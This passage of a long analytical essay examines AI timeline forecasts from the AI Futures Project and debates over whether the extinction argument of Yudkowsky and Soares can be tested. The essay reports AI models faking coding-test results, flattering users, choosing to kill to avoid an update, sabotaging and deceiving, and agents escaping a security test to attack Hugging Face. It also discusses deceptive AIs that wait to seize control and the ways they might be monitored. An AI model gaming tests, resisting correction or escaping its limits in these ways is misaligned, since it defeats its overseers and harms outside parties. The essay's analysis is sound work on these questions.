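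Alexander and Kokotajlo had nevertheless shared versions of the graph. Kokotajlo had said that a new data point was consistent with the prediction, but warned that it was too early to tell. After titotal complained, Lifland plotted simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. He agreed that the published curve did not represent those runs.

### Lifland's answer

Lifland replied on LessWrong for himself and Kokotajlo. They awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes, apologised for the graph, dropped the argument about release dates and accepted that the model might be better without RE-Bench. They first said the critique would not change their median much, but later added that it might.

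By then Lifland had revised the model, partly on suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. He had put the revision online without announcing it, and most of titotal's critique was about the original. The revision moved the time-horizon median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change was accounting properly for research getting harder as it goes on, which added 13 months to the time-horizon forecast and eight to the benchmarks-and-gaps forecast. Lifland also let the 10% figure vary. The revised models still gave roughly a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

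The revision made superexponential growth start later in many runs, but gave it about a 90% chance of starting eventually. titotal could see no reason for the delay. Lifland explained that the case for each doubling being easier than the last is strongest at very long time horizons. He said that going from 100 years to 1,000 is probably easier than going from one day to ten, but that it is hard to tell whether doublings get easier at shorter horizons. Much of the 90% chance applied to growth starting at horizons so long that it hardly affected the forecast.

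Lifland did not concede the main issue. He thinks a forecaster should include every factor that matters, even those that can only be estimated by intuition because there is no data. In his view, leaving out research speed-ups because nobody can measure them yet would amount to assuming they are zero. He said that someone who accepted his other choices but was certain that doublings do not become inherently easier would still get more than a 10% chance by the end of 2027.

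He did concede that the write-up should have been more open about this. He had hesitated to add a warning because he feared that people outside the Rationalist community would conclude the forecast was useless, and he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. As first posted, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* opened with its assumptions and forecasts but no such warning. The authors added one in December 2025, saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

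The model also played a smaller part in *AI 2027* than many readers supposed. Lifland estimated that it took about 5% as much effort as the scenario. Hundreds of people commented on the story, but almost none seem to have read the timeline model, and no reviewer raised titotal's objections. LessWrong's Oliver Habryka, who worked on *AI 2027*, described the model as a check that the story was not crazy. Kokotajlo thought this understated its role. He had set the story in 2027 based on his own median, which drew on a crude early version of the second method. The finished model then helped move that median to 2028.

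### Is a bad model better than none?

Lifland called the model the "least bad" one available. He argued that publishing it let people see where the dates came from and gave them something to improve. titotal offered no alternative and thought any model he built would also be shaky. He objected to people making life decisions based on a rough model that looked like rigorous research. He advised them to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that would backfire badly if their forecast was wrong.

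Mowshowitz praised the substance of the critique, though he disliked the word "bad" in its title. He agreed that the model should have included more uncertainty, and said he would probably keep something like the first method and use the list of gaps only to help him think. But he accused titotal of judging a forecast about people and technology by the standards of physics. He argued that people have to make decisions anyway, and that if they reject a rough estimate they will fall back on a vaguer one. He thought the criticisms affected the estimate of how soon a superhuman coder might arrive but didn't refute the general picture.

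A writer on AI policy made a related case on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that most people do almost nothing in response to AI, so the few who save less or change careers because of *AI 2027* are not the ones to worry about. Their choices usually do little lasting harm if AGI comes late. In policy, there may be no plan that works for every date, because someone who expects AGI in three years should seek influence now, while someone who expects it in 30 should build expertise first.

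Other readers said a bad model is not necessarily better than none. One cited the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and an influential paper on government debt that people used to defend austerity before critics found a spreadsheet error in it. Numbers like these can make a weak argument more persuasive than it should be. Gregory Lewis suggested using many different models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and giving little weight to the one behind *AI 2027*.

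Lewis's suggestion seems the best use of the model. The model can help show that a superhuman coder in 2027 was worth taking seriously in April 2025, since several sets of plausible assumptions led to that forecast. But it gives no reason to prefer 2027 to 2032, because FutureSearch's forecasters got the later date from the same method, and no measurement could have shown that their estimated gaps were too long. Lifland himself didn't fully trust the result. His overall median was 2030 when his preferred method gave 2028.

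### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the old timeline model and a separate takeoff model with a single model. It forecasts when there will be an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder.

The AI Futures Model first simulates the automation of coding, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. AI then improves at *research taste*, or choosing which experiments are worth running. Once AI can do both, the model simulates how fast it advances towards superintelligence through the feedback loop. The first version used METR's time horizons to set how capable an AI had to be to count as an automated coder.

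The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Titotal had found that this part of the old model implied an implausible past, and the authors had found their bug in the same part. The authors' own forecasts changed less than the model's, partly because the authors had never relied on the model alone.

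By August 2026, the project's authors saw serious weaknesses in basing forecasts on the trend in time horizons, though their *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a nice straight line a great place for a forecast to start. They did not know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They also said that reasonable people disagree about how much the trend will accelerate, and that this can change the forecast enormously. titotal had made much the same objection 14 months earlier.

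### Forecasting from speed-ups and sales

An update of 16 August 2026, the latest on the AI Futures Project's timelines as of late November, added two other ways of setting the requirement. The authors prefer *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at an AI company. They assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means no help at all. If *u* is the present uplift, *U* the uplift at full automation and *T* the doubling time, the wait is

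T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates that *u* is 2, *U* is 20 and *T* is five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive around May 2028. The full model is more complicated but gives similar results.

This method depends much less than the old model on the threshold chosen for automation. The full model puts the uplift at automation closer to 32 than 20, but using 32 here would add less than four months. In the old model, the disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic over the required horizon made a difference of 28 months, even without a superexponential curve.

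The other new measure is revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relationship to guess how much a company would earn when it first automates coding. Revenue is easy to check, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow, so they use five- to sevenfold a year instead of the recent tenfold.

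Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him about the same date, and became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three and they all feed into the same simulation of research and computing power. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation. They also admit they may have unintentionally favoured their existing views.

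The update also corrected the model's treatment of takeoff by including the time companies need to retrain an AI with better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The model's dates assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down, though the team's earlier documents had implied otherwise. Brendan Halstead, another author, thought the model was too confident. The model gave him a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%, partly to allow for whatever the model leaves out.

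titotal wanted models to have either a strong theoretical basis or a good match with existing data, and the new model has only some of each. Coding uplift is closer to what the authors want to forecast than a time horizon is, but they have little reliable data on it. Their main evidence for its growth is that Anthropic's staff, who reported a fourfold uplift in 2026, had put it at only 1.25 seven months earlier. That is a doubling time of about two months. The authors lengthened it to 3.5 because one model was unusually far above the company's trend, and Kokotajlo raised it to five out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth.

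The present level of uplift is just as uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's formula would put the automated coder in 2029 instead of 2028 if the true figure were 1.2, and in 2030 if it were 1.04.

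## Can the case for extinction be tested?

Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about what happens once someone builds a superintelligence, but they predict much less about what happens before then. Critics object that this protects their theory from evidence. A theory is *falsifiable* if it rules out some observation, as "all swans are white" rules out a black swan. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make the objection most fully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025).

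The three have a stake in the answer. They founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is "to enable the automation of all valuable work in the economy", and the people they criticise want governments to forbid work of this kind. When the essay by Barnett and colleagues appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader said this stake made it hard for him to take the essay in good faith. One of the three replied that he had published similar doubts since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. Another reader pointed out that MIRI depends on donors who fear AI. These motives are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but we can't judge from them whether it is right.

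Barnett and colleagues make four independent arguments against Yudkowsky and Soares. They say that the two offer parables instead of data, that their theory fits whatever current AIs do, that evolution is a poor guide to AI training, and that developers can make AI safe by trial and error, as engineers did with cars and planes.

### Must a theory of future AI predict anything now?

The complaint about parables is easy to confirm. One of the book's three parts is the story of the AI Sable. By the critics' count, the chapter on why AIs would acquire the wrong goals has about 800 words on two aliens watching Earth, over 1,400 on the imaginary chatbot Mink, and effectively no citations of research on real AIs. S.K., a pseudonymous LessWrong user who answered the essay almost line by line, calls the metaphors an unfortunate quirk and restates the book's claims in a few paragraphs without them.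 If the claims have other support, the parables are only a fault of presentation.

Barnett and colleagues ask that predictions about future AI follow from a theory with evidence behind it. They don't ask for evidence of a hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees. Its author is also wary of high probabilities of doom because the people who fear AI give such different reasons.

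The demand for evidence is right, but the evidence doesn't have to come from earlier AIs. An engineer can predict that a bridge will collapse under a load it has never carried, even if it doesn't creak under today's traffic, because other people have tested steel. Yudkowsky and Soares could likewise be right about superintelligence without predicting anything about chatbots, as long as the parts of their theory have passed tests elsewhere.

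Some defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares think logic can establish much of their case. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that if a person can already think of a way for an AI to pass its training by pretending, a superhuman AI could think of it too. That is a reason for concern, but it shows only that the strategy exists. Justifying a probability above 90% also requires knowing how often training would produce an AI that uses it. Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on the history of evolution in place of tests like those on steel, so their case depends heavily on whether the comparison between evolution and AI training is sound.

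An untestable claim may still be true, but holding one with great confidence is a problem. The difficulty also affects people who expect superhuman AI to stay friendly. They may predict exactly the same chatbots as people who expect it to stay friendly only until it can win, so neither side can refute the other by pointing to how polite the chatbots are. MIRI's view does conflict with the views of people who thought AI would soon stall or would never act on its own, and events can show who was right in those disputes.

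### Is good behaviour evidence of good motives?

Barnett and colleagues think existing AIs already count against the theory. Millions of people use them every day in situations their training never covered, and rarely, if ever, find one plotting to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the book's online supplement, under *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They write that companies trained these models over and over until they said friendly things, so the friendly output is little evidence of what produces it. A model can play a grizzled sea captain without becoming one. On another page, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice.

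The critics reply that this reasoning would make any kindness suspicious. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison the office, and the cookies fit both theories. We rightly dismiss the second theory unless there is a specific sign of murderous intent.

But we can trust the coworker partly because people have worked with billions of other people, very few of whom were poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligences, so the cookie argument doesn't show that the danger is small. Yudkowsky and Soares still need a positive reason to expect bad motives, since "we can't tell from its behaviour" is equally true of a good AI.

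They also can't treat misbehaviour as support for their theory and good behaviour as irrelevant. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance and thinks tests would uncover scheming 80% of the time if the theory is true and 40% of the time if it is false. Her estimate should rise to 67% if the tests uncover scheming and fall to 25% if they don't. The possible rise and the possible fall, each weighted by how likely it is, have to cancel out. Yudkowsky taught this rule himself in the Sequences.

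The supplement lists six cases of AI misbehaviour and describes them as just what the theory predicts. If the theory does predict them, an absence of misbehaviour would have counted against it, so the theory is at least slightly falsifiable. But on another page, *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AIs might never do anything unambiguously alarming while they are still too weak to be dangerous. If an absence of misbehaviour would barely have weakened the theory, the observed cases can't support it much, unless misbehaviour had seemed very unlikely beforehand. The charge that the theory fits everything is therefore exaggerated, but Yudkowsky and Soares never state how much an absence of misbehaviour would have changed their minds.

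### Alien drives, human drives or neither

Yudkowsky and Soares think that AIs have *alien drives*, a mixture of strange motives that lead to helpful behaviour in ordinary conditions and different behaviour in unusual ones. Barnett and colleagues say that every case on the list looks human, and point out that Hitler was a real person. They prefer a theory of *human drives*, in which a model picks up good and bad motives from the human writing it learned from.

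A third explanation for many of the cases is that the training process rewarded the behaviour. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum gives an example from 1998, in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for moving towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles. The program wasn't trained on human writing, so it can't have learned this from us, and the reward explains the behaviour without any mysterious inner purpose. The table applies the three explanations to the supplement's examples.

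| Behaviour | What it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" | human drives | the internet contains a great deal of such material |
| Nine of ten models, in a scenario Anthropic invented, chose or acted out killing a person to avoid an update | neither | people kill to survive, in life and in fiction, but an AI with almost any goal would also have a reason to |
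| Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked results in coding tests | neither | developers reward models for passing tests |
| ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update | neither | people tend to reward answers they like |
| Chatbots encouraged users' delusions, though they call this harmful when asked | neither | people also do things they call wrong, and a long conversation may override what the model knows |
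| AIs left to talk to each other drifted into strange gibberish | alien drives | few people talk this way and nobody set out to reward it |

The best evidence for alien drives is odd but unthreatening behavior. S.K. adds that some versions of ChatGPT and Claude developed an unexplained fascination with spirals. Such oddities show that training produces tendencies nobody intended, which is an important part of the theory, but not that a more capable model would pursue those tendencies at humanity's expense.

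In *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier also finds the motives behind current misbehaviour fairly easy to understand. Flattery keeps people using a chatbot, which makes money. Even Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that raged at a journalist after failing to break up his marriage, reminded her of a jealous ex-girlfriend. S.K. replies that Grok's transformation was not a human reaction. Grok was apparently instructed only not to avoid well-supported politically incorrect claims, and almost no person would respond to that by impersonating Hitler. Both can be right, since a model may draw on human material and still combine or trigger human behaviours in ways no person would.

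The laboratory cases also need careful interpretation. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Claude appears so often because its maker, Anthropic, runs most of these tests, so one can't tell from the number of incidents which company's models are worst. Their leading example is an early version of Claude Opus 4, a model released in May 2025. The research group Apollo Research found that the early version readily joined in sabotage and deception when its instructions invited such reasoning. Anthropic had no results from the same tests for the finished model, but judged from similar scenarios that its behaviour was roughly in line with that of other models. Extreme actions had become rare and hard to provoke, though they were still more common than in earlier models. Someone could cite this as evidence of a successful repair or of a growing problem.

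A more serious incident happened outside the laboratory in July 2026. The blogger Rob Bowley recounts in *The AI threat is real* that AI agents escaped the test environment during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. About 700 agents coordinated on a message board they had improvised. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's working servers, took credentials and downloaded private code. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and had to rebuild around a third of its network. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during a security test.

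We can't tell from the attack alone what the agents were after. It doesn't look especially alien, since human hackers also steal credentials and private code. But we don't need to assume the agents had absorbed human greed, because training that rewards success in tests could have led them to use any means available.

The attack is better evidence for instrumental convergence, since credentials and access to servers are useful to AIs with very different goals. It also shows that AIs can do real damage long before they are superintelligent.

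This was still one incident, not a controlled experiment. Agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to look for ways into computers, so attacking the wrong ones is a smaller step for them than it would be for an AI that books flights. The 700 agents also don't count as independent cases, because they read each other's messages and one agent's bad idea can spread to the rest. And breaking into a company's servers is very far from trying to replace humanity.

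Whether AIs would have alien or human drives may matter less than either side suggests. S.K. points out that if AIs had exactly our drives, aligning them might be no easier than stopping a nation from embracing Nazism. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly thinks that one person with superintelligence would be a disaster, because that person's wishes would differ from everyone else's. However, a human tyrant usually wants living subjects, so human drives would reduce the risk of extinction, even if they didn't reduce the risk of tyranny.

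The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a different reason for thinking the distinction is overrated. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he agrees that alien motives would be a problem in an AI that pursued long-term goals as hard as it could. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, which he says leaves much more room for error. An AI could have very strange tastes and still refuse to break the rules. Carlsmith also thinks that learning from human writing plausibly gives models a human-like understanding of concepts like honesty. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also fell short of his standard. On his view, why they didn't respect the limits of the test matters much more than whether their motives were human.

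### What evolution can tell us about training

To judge the comparison with evolution, it helps to know how companies train AI. A neural network contains billions of adjustable numbers, or *weights*. Developers give it an example, measure how wrong its output is and calculate how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. Then they move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. This method is *gradient descent*. For each weight *w*, the rule is

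new w = w − (step size) × (change in error per unit change in w)

A very simple network might have a single weight that multiplies its input. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the weight should be 3. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. With a step size of 0.05, the first two training steps move the weight to 1.8 and then 2.28, which raises the output to 3.6 and then 4.56. A large AI is trained by the same process, with far more weights and trillions of words.

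Natural selection also acts on results, regardless of how an organism produces them. Yudkowsky and Soares add to the example of contraception an online poll, in which they asked their followers whether they would pay $1 for a million children to be born, each with one of their chromosomes. Genetically, this is worth about 43,000 children of one's own (Yudkowsky and Soares say 21,739, but a child inherits only 23 of a parent's 46 chromosomes). Of more than 1,500 people who answered, 49% said no. Only 30% would pay $10,000. The poll was partly a joke, and they advise against taking it too seriously, but it illustrates how a mind can fail to want what its "training" selected for.

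Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds little information compared with the brain. The human genome has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes. Nearly everything a person knows comes from learning during life, which selection can't adjust directly. Pope (2023) made a similar point two years earlier in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Each generation of animals goes through billions of learning steps, but that learning is lost when the animals die, and selection then slightly shifts the mix of inherited traits. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the network that produces the behaviour.

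The critics therefore think human learning is a better comparison. Someone raised in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably agree. S.K. answers that people raised to condemn sex outside marriage often have it anyway. Upbringing evidently shapes values enough to make most people predictable, but not enough to guarantee how they will act when strongly tempted. This counts against both a guarantee of safety and the claim that training will almost certainly fail.

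Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the processes differ, but they draw the opposite conclusion. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they argue that the genome had too little room for a complete guide to when lying was safe, so it was simpler for evolution to make some people who really cared about honesty and friendship. Gradient descent, they say, has room for vast numbers of conversational tricks. It may therefore produce an AI that can predict what a good friend would say without being one, just as an AI can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

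This reply is ingenious, but it weakens the book's comparison between evolution and AI training. If human kindness came from a limit that gradient descent doesn't have, our craving for ice cream may have depended on that limit too. The more the two processes differ, the less we can infer from evolution's failures about how often AI training will fail. Evolution is still proof that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another, but the book's argument requires a much stronger claim.

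Another defence doesn't rely on evolution at all. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up caring about red barns, bright colours, smooth arm movements or its owner's approval, since all of these would get the barn painted. Adjusting each weight separately doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an AI rates a possible answer by the formula

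rating = a × (does it help?) + b × (does it please?)

where each question gets 1 for yes and 0 for no. If every helpful answer in training also pleases and every unhelpful one displeases, the training can reach zero error with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, with the reverse, or with any other pair that adds up to 1. The first AI wants to help and the second wants to please, but they behave identically until they face an answer that is pleasant and useless.

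The same example shows how developers could fix the problem. If they add pleasant but useless answers to the training and mark them down, *b* has to be 0. Quintin Pope gives roughly this answer to the ice cream example in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. There was no ice cream on the savannah, so evolution couldn't select against our ancestors' desire for it, but developers can penalise an AI for a bad habit once they see it.

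A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that this control is cruder than it sounds. Developers choose a way of measuring error and a rule for updating the weights, which would fit easily into DNA, and then see what works, rather than choosing the weights by hand. That is true of the update rule, but developers also choose the data, and evolution had no equivalent of a trillion words of human conversation.

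*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests dog breeding as a useful middle case. Unlike natural selection, breeders aim for a particular temperament, and they get mostly friendly dogs, though some still attack strangers. Gradient descent should be better at removing unwanted behaviour, because it can adjust every weight with every example, while breeders have to wait for a lucky mutation. But an AI might understand how it is being trained, which a dog can't, so the analogy may understate the risk.

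The disagreement is ultimately about situations that training can't cover. Developers can correct flattery because they can produce thousands of examples of it, but they can't safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over the world and penalize it for accepting. They can only simulate one, and a capable AI may notice the simulation. We can't determine what such an AI would do from either the evolution analogy or the study of gradient descent.

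### Does humanity get only one try?

Yudkowsky and Soares think this gap in the training is decisive. Developers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work the first time they are used on an AI that could.

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. Microsoft is far too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, yet it can't conquer the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range. If people genetically engineered their descendants to be cleverer over many generations, the result might be humans who could easily defeat the rest of us, but there would be many chances to notice problems along the way. Language models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept releasing models, finding faults and correcting them.

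S.K. replies that enhanced humans would keep most human instincts, whereas an AI might never have had them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue by analogy that if you tried to enslave young dragons, it wouldn't matter how slowly they grew, because they would roast you once they were mature. Barnett and colleagues object that since dragons don't exist, nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to tame.

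The reviewers Clara Collier and Jakub Kraus also think the book fails to justify such a sharp division, though neither dismisses the danger. Collier describes herself as a Rationalist who takes the risk from superintelligence seriously. She complains that the book's argument depends on a sudden leap to superintelligence, but the idea gets just two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky told her he doesn't think the argument depends on such a leap. She disagrees, because if AI improves gradually, people should get more than one chance and today's research should remain useful.

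Collier also notes that Yudkowsky has kept the same conclusion even though his premises have changed completely. In 2006 he expected people to design AIs by hand. He and Soares now argue that AIs will have strange values because companies train them instead. Collier calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence", meaning that they use facts about current AI when these help their case and rely on pure theory when they don't. This doesn't refute them, since a conclusion can have more than one good argument behind it. But if hand-designed and trained AIs are supposed to be equally deadly, the fact that companies now train them can't be much of a reason for alarm.

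In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, an article in *Lawfare*, Kraus (2025) finds the argument coherent but unfinished. He thinks nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to building space probes and nuclear reactors, where errors are hard to correct. Kraus replies that either side can choose analogies that suit it. For example, nuclear weapons developed from explosives, while the predecessors of superintelligence have mostly been fairly harmless chatbots. He also thinks ordinary precautions, such as using cheap AIs to monitor more capable ones and improving security at biology laboratories, would have made a takeover much harder for Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional scenario.

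On the "one try" argument, Kraus quotes their reply that an AI safe enough to test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare trusting the tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus suspects they are assuming a jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans. Pope attributes that jump to our ancestors becoming able to pass on what they had learned, so that knowledge built up across generations instead of dying with each person. He argues that this wouldn't apply to AI, because developers already preserve what their models learn. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* notes that Pope thinks human history supports no one's side, including his own.

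Yudkowsky and Soares are right that, however slowly AI improves, if it ever becomes able to defeat humanity, there will be a first time. But if it improves slowly, the first AI that could win would be almost identical to the last one that couldn't. Whatever made the earlier AI behave well would probably still work on the later one, unless the earlier one behaved well only because it knew it would lose. The argument therefore depends on either a jump in ability or an AI that is waiting for its chance. The second possibility is how Yudkowsky can say that he doesn't need a fast takeoff.

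Part of this second possibility is testable. An AI that would seize the world if it could should also be inclined to take smaller advantages, such as extra computing power or a chance to avoid retraining, and developers can offer these to see what it does. It would count against Yudkowsky and Soares if models increasingly refused such offers as they became more capable, even when they seemed to believe nobody was watching. It would count in their favour if models became better at taking them and hiding it, whether the motives looked human or alien.

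Such tests would catch an impatient or careless AI, but not one that turned down every small prize while it waited for the large one. S.K. thinks the best models can probably already tell when someone is testing them. No experiment can rule out a perfectly patient deceiver. But for one to arrive without warning, a developer would have to go from AIs that don't scheme to one that schemes flawlessly, without producing a clumsy schemer in between. This seems unlikely if progress is gradual.

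Yudkowsky and Soares allow for AIs that scheme clumsily, but expect people to get used to them. They write that when AIs try a little harder to escape, it won't be news, and that by the time an attempt succeeds it will be too late. Kraus thinks they are too quick to assume that society will sleepwalk into superintelligence, since job losses, scams or an act of bioterrorism could frighten governments into acting first. This part of the dispute is about how people respond to warnings, so it can be settled before a superintelligence exists.

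## Have the arguments become more confident?

Little evidence yet bears directly on whether superintelligence would kill everyone, so people's confidence in the answer should have changed slowly. Some critics think Rationalists have grown surer anyway. In April 2025 Yarrow Bouchard, a sceptic who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the people who keep forecasting AGI soon as "just saying increasingly small numbers to each other" and working each other up with excitement or anxiety. Others object that the forecasts are more precise than the evidence allows. In August 2026 a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that Kokotajlo's estimated chance of top-expert-level AI by the end of 2027 had gone from 25% to 23%. Another reader replied, "It was two coin tosses, it is still two coin tosses," arguing that nobody has a probability distribution for an unprecedented event.

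Growing confidence could mean higher probabilities of doom, earlier dates or narrower date ranges for AGI, or more categorical language. One person can move in different directions on these, so each is worth checking against what people said at the time.

### Probabilities of doom

Yudkowsky's view has changed the most. By about 2003 he had gone from wanting the singularity soon to worrying about AI's values. On April Fools' Day 2022 he announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", and despite the date he plainly meant most of it. He thought humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment in time, but that people should still try to improve the odds a little. In 2025 MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments acted.

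Most of that rise came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it can't have been a reaction to the recent boom. His reason was largely that alignment research, including MIRI's own, had gone badly. Two decades of failure are evidence that a problem is hard, but they are weaker evidence about methods MIRI hadn't been trying, such as training language models on human feedback.

Alexander's estimate has fallen, if it has changed at all. In March 2023 he wrote on his blog that, if forced to give a number, he would put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 33%. In June 2026 he gave a 20% chance that the first unstoppable AIs will want to eliminate humanity, which is a somewhat different event. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that his estimate was already 20% before he thought a pause was realistic.

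Kokotajlo's estimate has been high throughout. In June 2024 he told *The New York Times* that there was a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. In the summer of 2026 he put the chance of people losing control at over 50% if the race continued. In January 2026 a reader asked how P(doom) estimates at the AI Futures Project had changed. The answer was that bad news about governance had roughly cancelled out good news about the technical work, because companies were in more of a hurry than had been expected in 2022 but researchers had made steady progress in understanding what happens inside the models.

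On this measure, then, the charge fits Yudkowsky over 25 years but doesn't fit Alexander or Kokotajlo over the past few.

### The dates before AI 2027

Bouchard's description fits the dates much better, at least until early 2025. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reconstructs Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts from old posts, surveys and forecasting sites. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By November 2020 he thought there was an even chance that the point of no return would come by 2030, and by December 2022 his AGI median was 2027. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2032 by the end of 2024.

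Estimates of the years left until AGI shrank partly because time passed. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, while the wait it implied fell from about four and a half years to two and a half. Someone who heard him say "five years" and later "two or three" might have thought he was growing more extreme, though his predicted date hadn't changed.

AI researchers outside the community also began to expect AGI sooner. In a 2022 survey, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. Language models had improved a great deal in between, so the Rationalists' shift in those years can't all have come from talking to each other. The 2023 survey also shows that such dates are not very reliable. The AI Futures Project points out that the respondents' median was either 2047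 or 2116, depending on how the question defined AGI.

Yudkowsky has become much surer about what superintelligence would do, but less specific about when it will arrive. In 1999 he forecast superhuman AI for 2020. In 2021 he argued that AGI would probably come before 2050 but declined to give a date of his own. In 2025 MIRI said only that it would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

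### The dates since AI 2027

From April 2025 the medians moved later, then earlier again. Throughout the table, AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
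| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | little changed |

The April 2026 row subtracts the shift of about a year and a half that the authors reported. A reader took Kokotajlo's August figure from the project's charts.

*MIT Technology Review* reported in late 2025 that many other experts who worry about AI had lengthened their timelines that year. Malcolm Murray, a co-author of the *International AI Safety Report*, said that people were realising how uneven AI's abilities were and how slowly the real world changes, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian version of a *Guardian* article. If the community's members could only reinforce each other's alarm, they would not have lengthened their timelines.

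The AI Futures Project says that improvements to its model changed Kokotajlo's and Lifland's views more than new evidence about AI did. The new model conflicted with Kokotajlo's intuition that full automation of coding couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly followed the model.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's time horizons had kept growing quickly with new models, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

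By a simple calculation, roughly two-thirds of the shift came from a faster measured trend and one-third from a lower requirement, which he adopted because he was impressed. In January 2026 his date was about 46 months away, or 8.4 doublings at 5.5 months each. At 4 months each, the same doublings take 33 months, 13 fewer. Cutting the requirement from three years to one removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings, which takes off another six months. The real model is more complicated, but the total is close to the shift he reported.

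Some researchers at AI companies, whom Kokotajlo and Lifland respect, were sticking to even earlier dates, and the update counts this as slight evidence too. A forecaster at an AI safety organisation moved the same way in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, raising the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. The article calls these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that more thought might well change them.

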